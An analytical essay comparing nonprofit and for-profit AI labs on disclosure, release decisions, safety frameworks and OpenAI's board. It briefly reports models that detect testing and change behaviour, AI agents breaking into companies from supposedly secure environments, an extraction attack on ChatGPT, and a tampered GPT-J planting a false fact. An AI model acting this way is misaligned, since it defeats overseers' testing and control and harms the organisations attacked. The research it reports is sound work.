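The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure disclosure across developers. A 2023 paper of the same name introduced it to bring data to the debate over disclosure, which had very little. Researchers at Stanford and other universities choose 100 yes-or-no questions and award one point for each satisfactory disclosure about a developer's flagship model. In 2025, 34 questions covered the resources used to build the model, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its distribution and use.

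Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle any disagreement. In 2025 their initial scores matched on 89% of the answers. Each company can then contest its score or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points that year. A company therefore scores better if it puts effort into this process.

All questions count equally, so a company gets one point for releasing its weights and one for stating how much water it used in training. DeepSeek could therefore let anyone download its best model and still score only 32. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn points by accurately describing weak precautions.

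| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest score | OpenAI | Consortium model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | 48 | BLOOMZ, 53 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | StarCoder, 85 | 49 | StarCoder, 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | 35 | None scored |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, used public information that the researchers found themselves. It found that models with open weights did best, mainly because their developers disclosed more about data, labour and compute. BLOOMZ, the instruction-following version of BigScience's BLOOM, came second under Hugging Face's name. But Fortune (2023) reported that it scored 0% on both risks and mitigations (the steps a developer takes to reduce those risks).

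StarCoder, the BigCode collaboration's model, did much better in 2024. It received all 32 points for resources, and BigCode was the only developer to score any points for disclosing the copyright status of its data or the personal information in it. StarCoder also got full marks on risks, but still no points on mitigations. BigCode is evidence of what a project can disclose if it sets out to be open, but not of the effect of charitable status, since two companies paid for most of the project.

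The 2025 edition left out charities and universities because their practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". That assumption is reasonable, but leaving them out means the latest index can't be used to test whether nonprofits disclose more. OpenAI took part as a company even though a nonprofit controlled it.

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter, but some of the decline was real. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

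The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all for-profit companies that sell AI mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for what developers disclose because they take on some of the model's risks. A bank that builds a service on IBM's model, for example, may want to know whether the training data could get it sued. Hansmann thought customers trust nonprofits when they can't inspect what they buy, but IBM gains similar trust by letting outsiders inspect more.

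Scores for separate areas show that labs differ in what they disclose as well as in how much:

| Share of points in 2025 | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| Compute | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 44% | 22% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Mitigations | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
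| Monitoring after release | 100% | 57% | 43% | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Overall score out of 100 | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 32 | 31 |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nothing about compute but a fair amount about risks, while DeepSeek did roughly the opposite. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a safety mission, which may explain their openness about risks better than legal form does, since a nonprofit controls OpenAI while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. IBM has neither structure and did at least as well.

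### OpenAI's publication record

OpenAI has been both a charity and a company under a charity's control, so its record allows a before-and-after comparison.

| Model | OpenAI's form | Weights | Size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | Charity | Published | Published | Named |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Charity | Published in stages by November | Published | Described but not released |
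| GPT-3, May 2020 | Capped-profit company | Withheld | Published | Described, with the share of each source |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Capped-profit company | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Capped-profit company | Published | Published | Withheld |

In its early years OpenAI published papers and free software, such as Gym, a set of practice environments for AI programs. It also released the code and weights for GPT-1. For GPT-3 it still published a long paper stating the model's size and compute, but people could use the model only through OpenAI's servers.

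In June 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. The reasons were fairly candid, and the first was plainly commercial. A few months later, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

GPT-4's technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. When The Verge asked Sutskever about this, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected this to change as models became more powerful, and he said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early days.

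OpenAI then returned to open weights on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). That January, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, Altman had written that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes under a permissive licence but kept the training data private. In October, the same week it restructured, it also released weights for a model that sorts content according to a safety policy.

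OpenAI's legal form doesn't explain well when it disclosed more or less. It first held back a model while it was still purely a charity, and it described GPT-3 in detail more than a year after it began taking investors. It stopped publishing the most basic facts about its models with GPT-4 and started publishing some of them again with gpt-oss, but its legal form didn't change between GPT-3 and gpt-oss.

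Commercial value fits OpenAI's record of disclosure much better. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which had shown how much money such models could make. OpenAI kept releasing weights for less valuable models, such as its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022. It released the weights of gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed.

Safety is a good reason to withhold weights, because nobody can recall them after a release. OpenAI seems to have taken this seriously with gpt-oss. It delayed the release for more tests and trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. Safety is a weaker reason to hide a model's size, since knowing the number of parameters hardly helps anyone build a weapon. It could help a rival lab catch up, though, which anyone who fears an AI race may also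 consider dangerous. In such cases a lab has both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which led to the decision.

OpenAI's change of legal form still mattered indirectly, because a charity couldn't have sold Microsoft a share of its profits. So the record broadly supports the prediction that a lab discloses less once it has investors and products, except that OpenAI now publishes far more about the risks of its models than it used to. GPT-1's paper had no section on risks, whereas GPT-4 came with a roughly 60-page account of them.

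### What the law makes a lab publish

A charity's tax return is the only disclosure that its legal form directly requires. OpenAI's returns recorded changes to its mission, and the early ones showed what it paid leading researchers and spent on cloud computing. But after the staff and computers moved to the capped-profit company, the returns covered very little of OpenAI's work.

Stock market law requires more financial detail than charity law does. A listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes accounts every quarter and must tell investors about serious risks to its business. But neither law makes labs disclose their training data or safety tests.

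Newer AI laws in California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they handle risk. Both generally define such models by training compute. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's stricter duties normally start at 10²⁵. Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴, so it falls below both thresholds, as do Ai2's and EleutherAI's models. The EU also requires a public summary of the training data for general-purpose models of any size, with fines possible from August 2026. Future comparisons will therefore have to separate the data disclosures companies choose to make from those the EU requires.

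### Are nonprofits open because they are behind?

Ai2 gives away a model that few people would pay much for. If it had a model worth billions of dollars, it might become more secretive, as OpenAI did.

The fairest test is to compare Olmo 3 with company models of similar ability. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model was the best fully open model and came within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. Alibaba's Qwen 3, a close competitor, also has an open-weight version with 32 billion parameters. Alibaba scored 26 on the 2025 index and answered only one of the five questions about the properties of its training data, the one about the data's size. Ai2 published its training data. In this comparison the nonprofit discloses much more, though Alibaba has stronger models to protect and may train them on much of the data it used for Qwen 3.

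Companies that trail the leaders aren't necessarily open, either. In 2025, Midjourney and Mistral scored zero for disclosing the resources behind their models, though neither was far ahead of its competitors. Still, Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. No charity has trained such a model. OpenAI is the only lab under nonprofit control to have reached the frontier, and it scored lower than Anthropic and Google.

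Nvidia is the strongest counterexample to the idea that nonprofit status makes labs open. It declined to take part in the 2025 index, but in December it released Nemotron 3 with weights, training recipes and the data it had the right to redistribute. This openness helps Nvidia sell chips. Meta had a related reason for releasing Llama. It makes its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business.

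When a company publishes its work for strategic reasons, the work is just as useful to researchers, but the company can stop when its strategy changes. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A charity can stop publishing too, because no law obliges Ai2 to publish its next model. But a charity that exists to support open science would give up much of its purpose by stopping, and its donors would notice.

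### What full openness adds for safety

Anyone with a model's weights can look for ways around its safeguards, study its internal workings or retrain it. Researchers usually also need the training data to find out where a behaviour came from.

A 2023 study by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, shows the difference. They tested how much training text they could extract from language models. They gave Pythia and other models millions of short prompts and searched the output for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training text word for word. With Pythia they could search the actual training data, so they knew which passages the model had memorised.

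For models with open weights but secret training data, such as Meta's first Llama, researchers had to build a substitute for that data from nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. A match between a model's output and this collection was good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of a match didn't rule it out, because the passage might have come from a source the researchers didn't have. They could therefore estimate only the minimum amount a model had memorised.

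They then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 such passages, including people's contact details. The fully open models had let them check their method before they used it on a closed product.

Control over the training data also lets researchers test safeguards applied before training, which they could not do with only a finished model's weights. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but performed no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards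 had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

Full openness has limits as a safety measure. It gives attackers the same materials as defenders, and nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data. A deeper problem, described in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), is that some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Rost's wider conclusions rest on one person's ratings of six cases, but the testing problem is real. With open data, researchers could at least examine one possible cause by removing text that describes such tests and retraining the model. So far they can do this only with models well behind the frontier.

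## Do nonprofit labs take fewer risks than companies?

Outsiders can check whether a lab published its training data, but they rarely learn which safety tests it skipped. A few risky decisions are public, such as releasing a model or a dataset. In those cases, outsiders can work out what the lab knew, what it did and what happened afterwards.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI was still purely a charity on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any text fairly convincingly. It published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses its staff feared, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, but gives no example of anyone using GPT-2 in these ways. The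 staff called the partial release an experiment, admitted they were "not sure that it is the right decision today", and knew that other researchers could build a copy. They hoped the delay would limit the number of copies at first and give people time to discuss the risks.

OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
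| February | 124 million | Little beyond its own tests |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the last one |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in November that the May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the August version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremist groups could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism.

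OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Even if it were also right about 95% of human posts, most of the posts it flagged would be genuine if only one post in a hundred were machine-written. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 genuine posts, so about five out of six flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

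OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded it could not know about every threat. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents staged release as a way to gain time between model releases to weigh risks and benefits. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the delay had prevented harm or there had been little harm to prevent.

OpenAI set up its capped-profit company a month after announcing GPT-2 and still kept to its staged release plan for another eight months. Taking on investors did not noticeably speed up the release, but OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost little by waiting.

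Several other developers, including companies, followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, both companies, withheld their larger models. Ai2, a nonprofit, did the same with Grover, a model that could write fake news and help detect it. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, until researchers at MIRI persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent. But two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy in August, and the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September.

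Many academics thought OpenAI was too cautious in releasing GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative, with some accusing OpenAI of chasing headlines. Oren Etzioni, then Ai2's chief executive, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered misuse before each release. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

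The release of GPT-2 is a fairly good example of a charity being more careful than the danger turned out to require. It is much weaker evidence that charities are more careful than companies, since at least two companies were just as careful within months.

### EleutherAI publishes straight away

EleutherAI's volunteers did the opposite. They released GPT-J in June 2021 and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 for anyone to download.

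EleutherAI defended this policy in a blog post. It argued that safety researchers needed large models to study, and that models the size of GPT-3 could not be extremely dangerous because GPT-3 had been in use without causing a catastrophe. It said that studying these models now was better than waiting for dangerous ones. EleutherAI also thought that "most (>99%)" of the damage from GPT-3 had come from the paper announcing it, which showed that making a known design bigger worked, so any well-funded group could then build its own. Finally, it argued that keeping language models scarce would not protect the public from propaganda, just as banning Photoshop would not have solved the problem of faked photographs.

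*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on the larger model, adds that the release would mainly help people with less money and equipment, because the labs pushing hardest for more capable AI already had stronger models. It also concedes that open models might speed up work on capabilities, and says the case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances".

Some of EleutherAI's arguments are stronger than others. It gave no calculation for its figure of 99%. Being behind OpenAI was a good reason to expect little effect on the race to general AI, but a weaker reason to expect little misuse, because scammers care about which models they can run without supervision. EleutherAI led on that measure. Stella Biderman told the US Senate in a written statement that three of its models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out. The release would also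 help scammers with little money, not only academics. EleutherAI answered that a few very dangerous, well-funded groups cause nearly all the harm, which may be true of biological weapons but is doubtful for spam and fraud.

The largest labs also gained more from EleutherAI than the group expected in its paper, though mostly from its data. Meta used parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of training text, for its OPT and first Llama models. Microsoft and Nvidia used parts of the Pile for a model with 530 billion parameters.

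EleutherAI said in a post that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. The post gave no test for deciding whether to release models between those sizes.

People misused GPT-J. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained it on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan forum and let the resulting bots post there about 15,000 times in a day. Hugging Face, which hosted Kilcher's model, disabled downloads. A year later the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller said it was built on GPT-J.

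Researchers also made good use of GPT-J. One team used it to find where a language model stores facts and how to change them one at a time. As a warning, the French company Mithril Security then used this method to make a copy of GPT-J that named the wrong man as the first on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to EleutherAI's. The publicly known harm was small, and the research was valuable. EleutherAI could not have been sure of this outcome, but the risk seems to have been worth taking at this scale.

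At the time, Google and DeepMind kept their largest language models private, and Meta gave its largest OPT model only to researchers it had approved. These companies had commercial reasons for the restrictions and more to lose from a scandal. A nonprofit group took more risk than they did in releasing models, because it believed in openness.

Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 as a student, then helped found EleutherAI, and later ran Conjecture, a company that kept its research secret by default. His view of AI's danger seems to explain these choices better than each organisation's legal form does.

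### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In March 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web with their captions. Stability AI, which had helped pay for the work, trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION had gathered the links automatically, and nobody had looked at most of the pictures. Its software labelled images that were probably pornographic, and LAION tried to filter out sexual images of children. LAION warned users that the data was uncurated and recommended it for research rather than finished products.

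LAION had reason to expect trouble when it published a dataset in March 2022 that was more than fourteen times as large as an earlier one. In October 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had examined the earlier dataset, which had 400 million images, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist stereotypes.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked LAION-5B for child abuse images in 2023. Possessing such images is a crime, so he had to check them without downloading them. He took the links that LAION's software rated as most likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched for similar pictures, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the matches. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations had confirmed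 1,008.

That is roughly one suspected image in every 1.8 million links. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching only detects known images. Each image shows a real crime against a child, and models trained on such images may also get better at producing new ones.

LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It could not recall the copies people had already downloaded or change the models they had trained on it.

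LAION could have asked these organisations for help before publishing, as Thiel recommended to anyone collecting images on this scale. It didn't profit from skipping this step. It was a small volunteer group that had taken on a very large job without the staff or specialist knowledge to do it safely. Nonprofit status doesn't prevent this kind of carelessness, and a shortage of money makes it more likely.

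Companies that used LAION's data differed on whether to release their models. Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on the earlier, smaller dataset. In May 2022 it decided not to release the model, citing the offensive material in such data as one reason. Stability AI released its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, three months later.

Thiel could run his check only because LAION's list was public. OpenAI and Midjourney have also trained image generators on huge collections of pictures, but outsiders can't examine them. A count of known failures therefore makes open projects look worse than closed ones, even if both are equally careless.

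### A licence that forbids harm

BigScience tried to combine openness with control. When it released BLOOM in July 2022, it used a new type of licence that let anyone download and alter the model but banned thirteen kinds of use. For example, users may not exploit children, spread false information to harm people, interpret medical results or use BLOOM in policing and asylum cases. They must also tell readers that a machine wrote the text. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version has to impose at least the same restrictions.

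Such a licence is very hard to enforce. Someone has to notice the misuse, which may be happening on a private computer, then show that the text came from BLOOM and find out who produced it. BigScience was never a legal entity and could not sue, so a participant with rights in the model would have to. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are numbers calculated by a computer. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only those who accepted it as a contract. BigScience reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but there is no practical way to do this to a file on someone else's machine.

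No lawsuit over a breach of BLOOM's licence restrictions is publicly known. The licence probably has some effect on hospitals, police forces and large companies, whose lawyers read such terms, but it will do little to deter fraudsters, who are already breaking the law.

A nonprofit project first had the idea of a licence that bans certain uses, and companies took it up more readily than Ai2 did. Stability AI adapted the project's licence for Stable Diffusion within weeks, and Meta later attached its own list of banned uses to Llama. Ai2 tried something similar with Dolma, a training dataset it published in 2023, but switched to an ordinary open licence the next year.

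### Removing dangerous biology before training

In their 2025 experiment, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for a safeguard that would still work after someone downloaded the model. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues instead tried to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

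The team filtered the training text in two steps. Software first searched each document for about 6,000 terms connected with biological threats. If a document contained at least two of them, a small language model judged whether it was about dangerous biology or only used some of the same words. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. To measure the filter's effect, the team then trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

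The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They dropped about a third of an existing set of 1,273 questions because a model could often pick the right answer from the choices alone. On the rest, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

The filtered models were hard to retrain, but an attacker can still supply dangerous information in the prompt. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether a model could help with real laboratory work. A much larger model might also piece together some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering suits a narrow subject with its own vocabulary. Removing the ability to hack without making the model a worse programmer would be much harder, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

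Companies were working on the same idea. OpenAI filtered text on biological and other weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss, which it released in the same month, and Anthropic published its own experiment. Unlike the companies, EleutherAI's team released both its filtered and unfiltered models for others to compare and attack. In this case, a nonprofit with an open mission was at least as careful as the leading companies, and its precautions were much easier to check.

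### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured so far for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the new team, called Superalignment. OpenAI's nonprofit board fully controlled the company at the time.

The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by that date, so if its supply later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

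Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised share. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

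OpenAI does not publish how it divides its compute, so outsiders could not check the promise while it was in force and still cannot tell how fully OpenAI kept it. No ordinary company among its main rivals had made a comparable pledge. OpenAI looks worse partly because it promised more, but nonprofit control did not get the team the compute it was promised.

### Safety frameworks side by side

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, their rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve that had appeared on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into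 four areas with equal weight, so Anthropic's overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave seven experts evidence about nine companies, current to 3 June 2026, and asked them to grade each company in six areas.

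| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company controlled by a nonprofit | PBC | Part of an ordinary company | Ordinary company |
| **Stelling and colleagues** | | | | |
| Framework overall | 33% | 34% | 20% | 21% |
| Who decides and who checks | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Average of the other three areas | 33% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| **Future of Life Institute** | | | | |
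| Overall | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Harm from current products | C | B- | C | D- |
| Plans for controlling far more capable AI | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly have better frameworks on paper. The other ten companies that Stelling and colleagues scored average about 16%, less than half as much as those two. The gap is widest on who makes decisions and who checks them, where one would expect an unusual legal structure to matter. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

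In actual testing, Google DeepMind received the same grade from the institute's experts as the other two leaders, and its whistleblowing policy scored about as well as theirs. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit but did not rank ahead of Anthropic on either overall measure.

Using the index here is slightly circular, because its governance grade partly depends on a company's legal structure. Converting the other letter grades to numbers gives about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The order stays the same, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are almost level. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence.

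Stelling and colleagues warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. Their scores for Anthropic predate the February 2026 version of its framework.

Even the leaders did badly in absolute terms. None of the nine companies in the index had run trials to measure whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and hardly any had had their safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed this timing, so the others may have done no better.

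### Promises to pause

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have three different legal forms among them, have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's 2026 framework replaced a promise to pause even if competitors didn't with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

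Under clauses like these, if one developer releases a risky model without safeguards, a second may relax its own rules in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what OpenAI's framework commits the company to do. The framework prioritizes testing for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal group of safety experts recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice, subject to oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Coggins and colleagues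 conclude that the framework requests tests but does not require any.

They push this point rather far, since no voluntary document can force its author to do anything and almost every company's framework would fail by this standard. California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The fines make firm promises more meaningful, but also give companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

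The labs have a serious argument for promising to pause only if their rivals do. In Gan's race model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the safety that a common limit would bring. But that is still a significant gain, and a lab with a conditional promise forgoes it if its rivals don't pause.

This retreat is the clearest evidence so far of how a lab's legal form affects the risks it takes in a close race. On this question, labs have behaved much alike regardless of who owns them, as theory predicted for labs that distrust one another.

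### Too few labs, and founders who chose their form

Only two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have an unusual legal form, and they are not independent cases. Three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) later helped to found Anthropic. If both labs write better frameworks than Google or Meta, this may be because the same circle of people worried about dangerous AI from the start, rather than because of the labs' legal form.

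Founders choose their lab's legal form, and careful founders may prefer a charity or a public benefit corporation. To separate the effect of the founders from that of the legal form, a researcher would need cases of careful founders choosing an ordinary company and careless founders choosing a charity. There are hardly any clear cases of either among frontier labs.

Ordinary companies also vary widely. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 in the index and the French company Mistral 0.33, a much bigger gap than the one between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation, the Nevada version of a PBC, a month after its founding in 2023. It dropped this status in May 2024 without announcing it, and still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. When it received an F in 2026, it had been an ordinary company for two years, so the grade is weak evidence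 about whether the earlier status had made it safer.

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether nonprofit labs take fewer risks than companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from supposedly secure environments. No nonprofit lab has had such an accident, but that may be because none has built agents that capable.

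### Labs without a framework

All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored belong to companies. The six developers that had promised a framework in Seoul but not published one were five companies and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. Ai2, EleutherAI, BigCode and the Swiss AI Initiative are not known to have published such a framework. They test their models for harmful answers but have not said which results would make them stop.

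This matters less than it would at OpenAI, because a weak model limits the harm anyone can do with it. Suppose one lab's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at serious misuse, but its model is good enough that one in ten of the remaining attempts succeeds. Overall, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A second lab has no safeguards, but its model is so weak that only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The second lab's model is ten times safer, regardless of who owns either lab.

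Publishing weights adds another risk. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models behaved worst in a comparison of leading models acting as autonomous agents. Companies build most of the leading open-weight models, so this result is about openness rather than nonprofit status. But as its models improve, a charity that publishes everything takes on the same problem.

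Europe's new nonprofit laboratory, the EFAI, may be the first of these projects to need a safety framework. The EU's stricter safety duties normally apply once a model's training uses 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, less than a tenth of the yearly funding the laboratory's private partners have promised. If the laboratory released such a model in Europe, it would have the same legal duty as a company to assess and limit the most serious risks.

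## Has OpenAI's nonprofit board restrained the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has openly overruled management once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days. Since then the board has relied on a less public check, a committee that can delay or stop the release of a model.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came from outside. A majority of the six could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could legally overrule them, because a charity has no shareholders who can vote its directors out. Three other directors had left earlier that year, which cut the majority needed from five votes to four.

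On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, heard the news only minutes before the public. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

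Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for everyone. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman.

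Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed more about the directors' reasons. Sutskever testified in October 2025, before the trial, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal.

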